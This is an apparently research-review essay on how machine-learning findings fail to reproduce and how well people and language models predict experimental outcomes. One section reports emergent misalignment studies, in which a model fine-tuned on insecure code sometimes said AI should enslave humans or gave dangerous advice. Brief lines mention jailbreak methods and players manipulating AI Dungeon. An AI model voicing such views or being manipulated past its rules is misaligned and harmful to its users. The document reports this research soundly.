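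The reason a method fell short is usually more informative than a low score. Mixtures of experts suffered from uneven routing and a shortage of memory, which better engineering could fix. CapsNet lacked the parse trees that the whole argument for it depended on, so larger computers alone would probably not help. Layer-by-layer pretraining worked, but other methods made it unnecessary, and it could become useful again only if those methods developed problems.

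Results at several model sizes also help, if the models were tuned properly at each size. The dispute over Muon shows that even specialists find this hard to guarantee. No experiment can prove that an idea will never work, so a forecasting question needs a deadline. Asking whether a leading image model will use capsules by 2030 sets a date for checking the forecast, which asking whether capsules will ever succeed does not.

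## Published findings that failed to reproduce or shrank

A published finding can fail in three ways. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce the result, as with many results in deep reinforcement learning. The result may hold although the explanation for it was wrong, as with batch normalization. Or it may hold only under narrower conditions than the original claim suggested, as with the lottery ticket hypothesis.

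### How often an outsider can reproduce a paper

The largest count is in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), which draws on Raff's notes from trying to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He succeeded with 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%.

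Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers. He had more success with papers that stated their training settings, and with those that had more tables and fewer equations per page. Year of publication, venue and whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference. Readability was the strongest predictor, but this result is partly circular. Raff measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, and he would keep rereading a paper he was struggling to reproduce.

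Raff rarely suspected a false result in the other 36.5% of the papers, and mostly blamed missing steps, unclear notation and unstated settings. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off, so he might have reproduced some of the 93 failures with more time. But he chose papers that interested him, including many well-known methods that others had already reproduced, which probably raised his success rate. A successful reproduction also repeats any unfair comparison in the original paper.

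### The same algorithm with different random numbers

Deep reinforcement learning can teach a neural network to make a simulated robot run. Each training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's starting weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a popular algorithm called TRPO ten times on a running task, HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). This shows how far apart two such averages can be, but there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and most will produce a smaller difference.

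They also compared three existing programs that all implemented TRPO, using the same settings. The table gives the average reward on two tasks.

| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

A new method that scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah could have five times TRPO's score or half of it, depending on which implementation of TRPO the researcher had downloaded. Even a real difference in score may not reflect better behaviour. In a swimming task, Henderson and colleagues found that a program could score about 130 by curling up and flailing.

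According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also reported only their best runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a method that has no effect will appear to help.

### Older methods after proper tuning

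Sometimes a new method achieves its reported score but isn't actually better than older methods. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three recurrent networks for predicting the next word. The LSTM dates from 1997 and uses gates to control what its memory keeps. The recurrent highway network (RHN) was a recent design with record scores, and an automated search had found the third, NAS. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, dropout and a few other settings for each network over thousands of training runs.

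The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. The networks have about 24 million parameters, except the earlier LSTM, which has 28 million.

| Network | Penn Treebank, best earlier figure | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
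| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Tuning improved all three networks on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, but it most helped the LSTM, a 20-year-old design, which went from five points behind NAS to slightly ahead. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of one point was enough to rule out chance. They think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which is nearly unavoidable while developing a new method. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the RHN were about equal, and neither matched the best published RHN, which had trained roughly ten times as long.

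In 2019, Li and Talwalkar re-tested automated searches for network designs. In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues re-tested metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two things are. In both fields, older or simpler methods held up well against newer ones. Claims about faster optimizers also relied on comparisons with badly tuned baselines.

### Batch normalization and its explanation

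Batch normalization undoubtedly works, but the reason its inventors gave for it has not survived. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each unit, batch normalization takes the unit's values x across the batch and replaces them with

γ × (x − batch mean)/(batch standard deviation) + β,

where the network learns γ and β. Values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before the multiplication by γ. If changes in earlier layers add 100 to all four, the result stays the same.

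In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy reported that their method let an image network reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. They argued that each layer normally has to learn from inputs whose distribution keeps changing, because the layers before it are learning too. They called this change internal covariate shift and said their method sped up training by reducing it.

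In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the 2015 explanation that batch normalization helps training by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They added random noise to the values just after normalization and changed the noise's average and spread at every training step, which made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network with no normalization. If stable inputs were the source of the benefit, it should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than one without any.

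The same noise stopped an unnormalized network from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. The experiment shows only that removing them isn't the main way batch normalization helps.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift in a way more relevant to training. They calculated how a layer's weights should change, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated it again. A bigger difference meant the earlier layers had disturbed the later one more. Batch normalization often increased this difference. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear steps, the two calculations nearly agreed without normalization and were almost unrelated with it, yet the normalized network trained far better.

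Their own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step. This explanation has problems too, because *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found the smoothing only at high learning rates, which suggests that large steps cause some of it.

If the loss is a parabola with curvature a and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1 and a = 21, that is −1.1, so every step overshoots and ends 10% further away. Training is stable only while the curvature is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that in batch-normalized networks trained with very small steps, the curvature measured between one step and the next still settled just above 2/η. That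 threshold is high when η is small, so batch normalization had not kept the loss smooth in these networks.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that reducing internal covariate shift "seems not to be a valid explanation" for why batch normalization works. It also defends the method's inventors on the grounds that machine-learning papers make thousands of equally vague claims every year. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) built on the claim, calling internal covariate shift an important problem and proposing a new method to address it. That method may still help for some other reason.

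### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which is called pruning. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network with random starting weights already contains a much smaller network that could have learned the task alone. Trained by itself, this winning ticket would match the full network's accuracy in no more steps. They found tickets as follows:

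1. Train the full network.
2. Delete the smallest weights.
3. Reset the remaining weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train the smaller network.

Small image networks fitted the lottery ticket hypothesis well, but in larger ones the procedure for finding tickets often failed at ordinary learning rates. Frankle and his colleagues then changed the method to reset the remaining weights to their values from a little way into training. This worked in larger networks, but it supports only the weaker claim that a ticket exists once the full network has trained for a while, not that it exists from the start.

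Jeffares and van der Schaar are more generous in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They consider the evidence strong that winning tickets exist broadly, but agree that the original procedure is highly sensitive to training settings. The larger disappointment was that, despite a lot of effort, nobody has found a practical way to identify a ticket in advance, which would let people train a small network instead of a large one. The known method requires training the large network first. If each round of pruning removes a fifth of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave about 11% of them and require ten training runs before the ticket's own. Even with a shortcut, current chips might not run such a sparse network much faster. In 2023, Frankle said that he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area, though he thought the paper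 still had lessons for how to do science.

### Reasoning gains that shrank

After DeepSeek published its method for training models to reason with outcome rewards, many groups applied reinforcement learning to small models and reported higher scores. They most often tested on the 2024 AIME, whose two versions together have 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested these models, all on the same hardware and software, with ten seeds each. The seed affects only how a finished model samples its answers. Every model in the table except the first was made by applying further reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on R1's answers.

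| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% over its starting model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. The starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across random seeds, so a team that tested it five times without changing it and reported the best result would, on average, report a gain of 5.6 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster could change its score by up to 8 points.

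They conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. This seems slightly harsh on FastCuRL, which gained 4.7 points on the 2025 exam, more than twice the standard error of about 2.0, and did about as well as DeepScaleR on the four other tests they used.

Reinforcement learning gave larger gains when it started from a base model. One version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on the 2025 AIME. Even random rewards can raise Qwen's MATH-500 score. Gains from fine-tuning on reasoning written by larger models held up best. This method raised another Qwen model from 7.3% to as much as 41.0% on the same AIME, which fits DeepSeek's finding that small models improve more by training on a stronger model's reasoning than through their own reinforcement learning.

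The re-test also casts doubt on an earlier report that this kind of training makes a model's answers less varied, so that the model improves less, or even does worse, when allowed many attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant loss with five or ten attempts. But DeepScaleR's advantage on the 2024 AIME fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up when allowed enough attempts.

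### Surprised by the result and again by its retraction

A reader who trusts published results can be surprised twice by the same finding, first when it appears and again when it fails to reproduce. For example, someone who gave each of Narang and colleagues' 51 transformer variants a 95% chance of lowering the loss would have expected two or three to fail, but 36 did. Readers may also learn of a failure late or never, because people can keep repeating an explanation after experiments have undermined it, as they did with the learning-rate explanation for the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws.

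A person or program that learns to predict experiments from the literature will also learn its errors. For example, a program trained on papers from before mid-2017 would wrongly learn that recurrent highway networks beat LSTMs, and testing it on other papers from the same period would not expose the mistake. If a fifth of the recorded answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, a predictor that always gives the true answer scores 80%, while one that has learned every error can score 100%.

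The published scores for highway networks were probably accurate for the programs and settings that produced them, and batch normalization did speed up training. The claims about which design was better and why a method worked were much less reliable. A predictor trained on the literature should therefore be more reliable at predicting the score of a fully specified set-up than at predicting which design would win a fair comparison.

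## How well people and models predict single experiments

A predictor that learns from published papers will pick up their mistakes, but it may still forecast new experiments well. Researchers can test this by hiding a result, asking for a prediction and comparing the two. They have run several of these tests since 2025, mostly on language models, because AI agents can now propose far more experiments than anyone can run. Only one of the large tests included human machine-learning researchers.

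### Experts choosing between two published ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The predictor read a description of each method, without results, and said which had won on more benchmarks. The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes per pair.

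The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

| Predictor | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned system, full test set | 1,585 | 77% |
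| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, which is what coin tosses would achieve. The 60.0% is no evidence of individual skill either, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic by their scores on the same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average about 69%. (Selection helps less when people tend to give the same answers, as experts may.)

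With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Assuming the system's mistakes were independent of the experts', its lead of seven pairs is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be luck.

These pairs may also have been unusually hard. The paper's introduction calls them a challenging subset, although its description of the method mentions only sampling by topic. A system that was right 77% of the time on every kind of pair would get 29 or fewer of 45 right only about 4% of the time, so the subset was probably harder than the full set. It is therefore a mistake to compare the experts' 48.9% with the system's 77%.

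A bigger limitation is that the experts were choosing between published ideas. An idea that fails outright seldom gets into a paper, so they mostly had to rank methods that had already survived some testing. They may still be very good at recognizing ideas that will fail outright, which is the skill a researcher mainly needs when deciding what to try next. The 48.9% result is little evidence either way about that skill.

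The answer key is also imperfect, because it records which method won in the paper, which may not be the one that would win a fair comparison. The fine-tuned system may have learned what kinds of method papers tend to report as winners. Wen and colleagues looked for 289 possible biases like this, such as a preference for more specialized methods. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the bias favored the winner and 68.5% on the others, so these biases could explain only part of the system's success.

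The unpublished ideas came from a study in which researchers spent about 100 hours implementing each one. This is the most realistic test in the paper, because nobody had filtered the ideas by whether they worked, but it has only 33 pairs. Someone guessing at random would get at least 21 of them right about 8% of the time.

According to the paper, models without fine-tuning did "no better than random guessing", with GPT-4.1 scoring 51.9%. That description is a little unfair, because the team showed each pair in both orders and marked the model wrong if its answer changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that picked an idea arbitrarily and stuck to it in both orders would score 50%. A model that scored 51.9% could therefore have some real knowledge but also tend to favour whichever idea came first.

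The experts gave no probabilities, so the study can't show whether they knew which of their answers to trust. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences apparently did know. They predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly, but were right on 80% of the questions they rated most predictable and 5% of those they rated least predictable. Language models scored 14% to 26% and did not reliably distinguish their good predictions from their bad ones.

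### Benchmark leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built a larger set of pairs from the leaderboards on PapersWithCode, a website that collected reported benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,619 pairs and tested it on 869. The model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning before answering scored 71.35%.

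In their main test, Mule and colleagues grouped ideas by year and split each group between training and testing, so both sets covered the same years. A model could therefore learn from the training pairs which approaches were winning in a given year and apply that to other methods from the same year, which nobody forecasting a new experiment can do. Mule and colleagues also left out close contests, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores. They report that the model's predictive skill carried over to newer benchmarks outside language processing and to the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues, which makes it less likely that the skill came only from memorizing which approaches were popular.

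### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a score rather than make a choice. They started from working programs for eight old data-science contests, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. Three language models proposed changes one at a time, wrote the code and ran it, producing 269 usable results out of 288. Five models then read the task, the program, its current score and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. To compare results across tasks, the team divided each score change by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

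| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is 1 if predictions and outcomes lie on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. If predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves, a laboratory that runs only the idea with the highest prediction can expect a fraction √R² of the gain it would get from the best idea. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is 70%.

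The slope is how much the prediction changes, on average, for each unit of actual change. When an idea raised the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes.

That description of the graph is correct, but a forecaster whose predictions were right on average would show the same pattern. Part of every outcome is unpredictable, and the largest changes tend to be those where that part went in the same direction as the predictable part. For such a forecaster, the slope equals R². The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, above its R² of 0.49, so its predictions were somewhat too large. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change, which is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3. Someone who has only the predictions when deciding which experiments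 to run should therefore scale them down.

The 82% for direction should also be compared with the score of someone who knew only whether each idea was meant to help or harm, who would be right up to about 74% of the time. The team had told the proposing models to try to improve the score with half of their ideas and worsen it with the other half, using changes that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. About two-thirds of the ideas meant to help did so, and only about one in five of those meant to harm improved the score. The predictors did not see the instructions, but they may have recognized a change that its proposer thought was bad.

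Including deliberately harmful ideas also spreads out the results, which makes them easier to tell apart. R² would probably be lower if every idea were meant to help, as is usual in research. On the other hand, the team ran each idea only once, so some of what the models failed to predict was noise.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The R² for Opus 5.5's predictions was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra was asked for a harmful change and proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times as strong. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

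### Errors against a noise floor

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much of the prediction error could possibly be removed. Their benchmark tests how well a model chooses experiments, which a separate coding agent then carries out. For the prediction test, they took 1,173 of these experiments from four tasks. The predictor read a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores.

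Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the run, and capped the result at 2. If scores had usually moved by 4 points and a prediction was off by 2, the error would be 0.5. Two rules that require no understanding serve as baselines. Predicting that the score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. To estimate the noise, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each. Because of this noise, even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.211.

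Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half the gap between the last-score rule and this floor, which implies a model error of about 0.41. Measured from the better of the two rules, the models have closed about 43% of the gap. The true share is probably larger, because the floor leaves out the noise from a coding agent carrying out the same description in different ways. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and their fitted curve reaches 90% of the gap closed in October 2030. Only models made these predictions, so the test doesn't show how people would compare.

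### Learning from past experiments

The models in Bansal and colleagues' test had no earlier results to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much earlier results improve predictions. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine settings, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics chips, and had Claude Opus 5 predict results it had not seen. The table shows how closely its ranking of the experiments matched the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column gives the better of two standard statistical methods that used the same earlier results.

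| Setting | Records given | Without records | With records | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Training on another model's mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

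On average, the records raised the correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. They mattered more than the choice of model. In the first setting, Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models, and the weakest with records (0.638) beat the strongest without them (0.621). Letting a model reason longer raised its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648.

Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.628 to 0.729 across five pretraining set-ups. They can also mislead. One test experiment changed the Muon optimizer in Nanochat, a small model whose standard recipe already used Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other set-ups, so a statistical method that averages the most similar records predicted a gain of 0.018. The model without records predicted a loss of 0.035, close to the actual loss of 0.036, presumably because it had access to the recipe and could infer what the change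 would replace.

A small model can predict results well if it is trained on enough records of the same tasks. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on about 497,000 programs and their printed output. On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted general model. Familiarity with the tasks explains some of this advantage. When predicting a program's validation score, the trained model came within 5% of the true value 78.1% of the time and the general model 18.6%, while a rule that ignored the program and used only the task's past results did so 55.2% of the time.

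Predictions become less reliable once people use them to decide what to propose. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for proposing experiments that a predictor rated highly, because running tens of thousands of proposals would have cost millions of dollars. The model's proposals drifted away from the experiments in the predictor's records, and eventually the predictor ranked them worse than chance. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by running some of the top-rated proposals and adding the results to the records. Any laboratory that runs only the experiments its predictor rates highly faces the same problem, because those experiments will include many that are overrated.

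Imperfect predictions can still save work. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a predictor to a research agent so that it ran only the most promising candidates. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments.

### What kinds of experiment these tests contain

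AI agents or published papers supplied most of the experiments in these tests, and both tend to stay close to known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in their benchmark. Some followed a standard recipe with new settings, some combined published components, and some altered a component. None of these solutions, nor any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions were similar, with 72% combining published components, 20% following a known recipe and 8% altering a component.

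*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let six models propose their own experiments after each had read seven new papers. The models set a threshold for each result and stated the probability that the result would pass it. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the proposers had ranked last. Even when free to choose, the models proposed few experiments that opened a direction the paper had merely suggested (5%), and 44% of their proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone.

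The agents' forecasts beat a rule that always predicts the average success rate, but they were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had not done the background reading. Whether a result counted as a success also depended on the threshold each group chose. Four groups of agents tested whether a model's own mistakes disrupt its output more than random errors do. Reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but only the three groups that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed, and the fourth failed because it had chosen 8.

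Some famous surprises would have suited these tests. Wen and colleagues could have asked their experts whether deep networks or hand-designed features would do better in 2012, and whether outcome rewards or process rewards would do better in 2024. Grokking would not have suited the tests, because someone would first have had to think of training a model for an extremely long time. Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiments used models with 100 to 190 million parameters, and Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, so neither test could show an effect that requires a very large model or a very long run.

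Small variations are in one respect harder to predict than the famous results, because most of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' experiments had so little effect that chance could decide whether a score rose or fell. When the team excluded changes smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, all five models predicted the direction correctly more often. A forecaster with a middling score on these tests may therefore still be good at predicting large, familiar kinds of effects. The score is almost no evidence of how well they would predict effects that nobody has yet imagined.

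### Emergent misalignment, a surprise with a survey

Before releasing *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked other researchers about an effect that few people had imagined. The team had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, or by giving dangerous advice. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions selected to show the effect. The effect disappeared when the team changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the insecure code alone could not explain it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that Betley and Tan's team found the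 effect by accident.

Owain Evans, who led the team, described the survey when he announced the paper on X. Researchers read a long list of possible experimental results and rated how surprising each would be. The real results were mixed in with the others, which helped keep the questions from giving away the answers, and the researchers found them highly surprising. But these ratings don't show whether the respondents would have given the effect a 1% chance or a 15% chance, and people may call a result surprising partly because it is disturbing.

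Studies from 2026 have questioned how large and how robust the effect is. Researchers usually measure it by having another language model judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related text. A rate of a few percent may therefore come from almost any unusual training data. GPT-4o's 20% is harder to explain that way, though the models and questions differed.

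In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with risky financial advice, then alternated between training on bad and good advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent further bad advice from bringing it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid reversal disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Despite the paper's title, this casts more doubt on how easily the effect reverses than on whether it exists.

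Li and colleagues argue that the effect was predictable. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test question's list was from the average list for the training prompts. After training, the closer questions tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The form of the data also mattered, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

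The correlation looks stronger than it would for single questions because the researchers compare averages over groups of up to 20 questions and show the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest. It also predicts which questions will bring out malicious answers once someone knows that the training produces such answers. The experts surveyed in 2025 had to judge whether insecure code would produce them at all, which is harder, and an explanation published 18 months later cannot show that they should have known. A better test would be to publish predicted misalignment rates for a new kind of training data before anyone trains a model on it.

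## How often results surprise, and what the rate means for prediction

The surprise rate for a stated set of experiments is the number of surprising results divided by the total number of results. Betley and Tan's survey shows that emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but neither one well-documented surprise nor a long list of famous ones gives the total needed to calculate a rate. Ten surprises would be a rate of 10% if they came from 100 experiments, and 0.1% if they came from 10,000.

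### From published results to all results

A random sample of papers can overstate how often results surprise, because researchers decide what to publish partly by what they found. Suppose that 5% of all results are surprising, and that researchers publish a surprising result with probability 0.8 and any other result with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 experiments, 50 have surprising results, and researchers publish 40 of them. They also publish 95 of the other 950. So 40 of the 135 published results, or about 30%, are surprising, which is about six times the true rate.

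The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a surprise start at 1 to 19, and publication multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8, which gives 8 to 19. If lecturers and journalists then mention a surprising paper ten times as often as an ordinary one, the odds become 80 to 19, and 81% of the results a newcomer hears about are surprising.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for machine learning. The table shows how much they matter. In every row, 30% of published results are surprising.

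| Chance of publication, surprising result compared with others | True surprise rate |
|---|---|
| 8 times as high | 5% |
| 4 times as high | 10% |
| 2 times as high | 18% |
| the same | 30% |
| half as high | 46% |

The last row is possible because some surprising results are unwelcome. According to Science News' *12 reasons research goes wrong*, journals favor new findings and rarely print negative results. Wen and colleagues observe that many AI ideas that look promising fail when implemented. Such a failure may surprise the person who had the idea, but few others will hear of it.

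Publication can make unexpected successes look more common than they are, and unexpected failures less common. Suppose that out of 100 experiments, 2 succeed unexpectedly, 20 fail unexpectedly and 78 turn out as expected, and that their chances of being published are 80%, 5% and 10% respectively. On average, about 10 results would be published, and 25% of them would be surprising, close to the true rate of 22%. But 62% of the published surprises would be successes, compared with 9% of all the surprises. A reader of the published results would get the rate of surprise nearly right but be far too optimistic about untested ideas.

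### Surprises that nobody counts

Some surprising results are lost before anyone decides whether to publish. Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues analyzed 3.3 million reported findings about how molecules interact, according to Chemistry World. They concluded that earlier findings were influencing molecular biologists too much, and that some of the reported results could therefore be false. Machine-learning researchers can also let expectations affect their results without being dishonest. If an old method does badly, as they expected, they may stop tuning it. Melis and colleagues found that the LSTM beat newer models on two datasets only because they had tuned it just as thoroughly.

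Other surprises never happen because nobody runs the experiment. A laboratory that always stopped training when test accuracy stopped improving would never have seen grokking. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a finished model can also have abilities that nobody knows about until someone types the right request. The paper's example is AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing. Players manipulated it into discussing any subject they liked.

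Hindsight bias also lowers the apparent rate of surprises. Publication and retelling usually raise it, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the effects that lower it. A trustworthy rate requires a complete record of a set of experiments, including the predictions.

### Complete records in other sciences

Psychologists have made such a record for molecular biology. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analyses recordings of 12 meetings at three leading laboratories, where scientists discussed 165 experiments with 417 results. The table shows how the surprise rate falls as the definition of surprise becomes stricter.

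| What counts as a surprise | Results | Share of all 417 |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicted the scientists' prediction | 223 | 53% |
| It also recurred in a follow-up experiment | 84 | 20% |
| The scientists then explained it by theory, not by a fault in the method | 51 | 12% |

The scientists at first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 contradictory results. That was often reasonable, since 70 of the 154 they followed up did not recur. They never followed up the other 69 contradictory results, so the 20% figure is a minimum. It would be 29% if those had recurred at the same rate.

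Strictly, none of these figures is a surprise rate, because the scientists did not state probabilities. A result that contradicts a prediction made with 60% confidence isn't very surprising. Scientists may also bring puzzling results to meetings more often than routine ones. Times Higher Education reports that Kevin Dunbar, who made the recordings, found unexpected results in more than half of the experiments discussed over six years. His count probably includes the same meetings, so it adds little independent support.

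*Preclinical Cancer Studies Not as Reproducible as Thought* (Akst) describes a study in which 196 scientists gave a 75% chance that repeating each of six published mouse experiments would produce similar results. None of the six did. If a result counts as a surprise only when forecasters gave it less than a 10% chance, the surprise rate was zero, because the scientists had given each failure a 25% chance. But if the six outcomes were independent, the chance of all six failing would be 0.25⁶, or about 1 in 4,000.

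The scientists' errors probably had a common cause. In Connecticut Public (2017), Kimmelman, one of the researchers, suggests that the forecasters either trusted the original reports too much or were too optimistic that other laboratories could make the procedures work. Either mistake would affect all six forecasts. Trainees did about as well as experts, and those who knew the particular field best did slightly worse.

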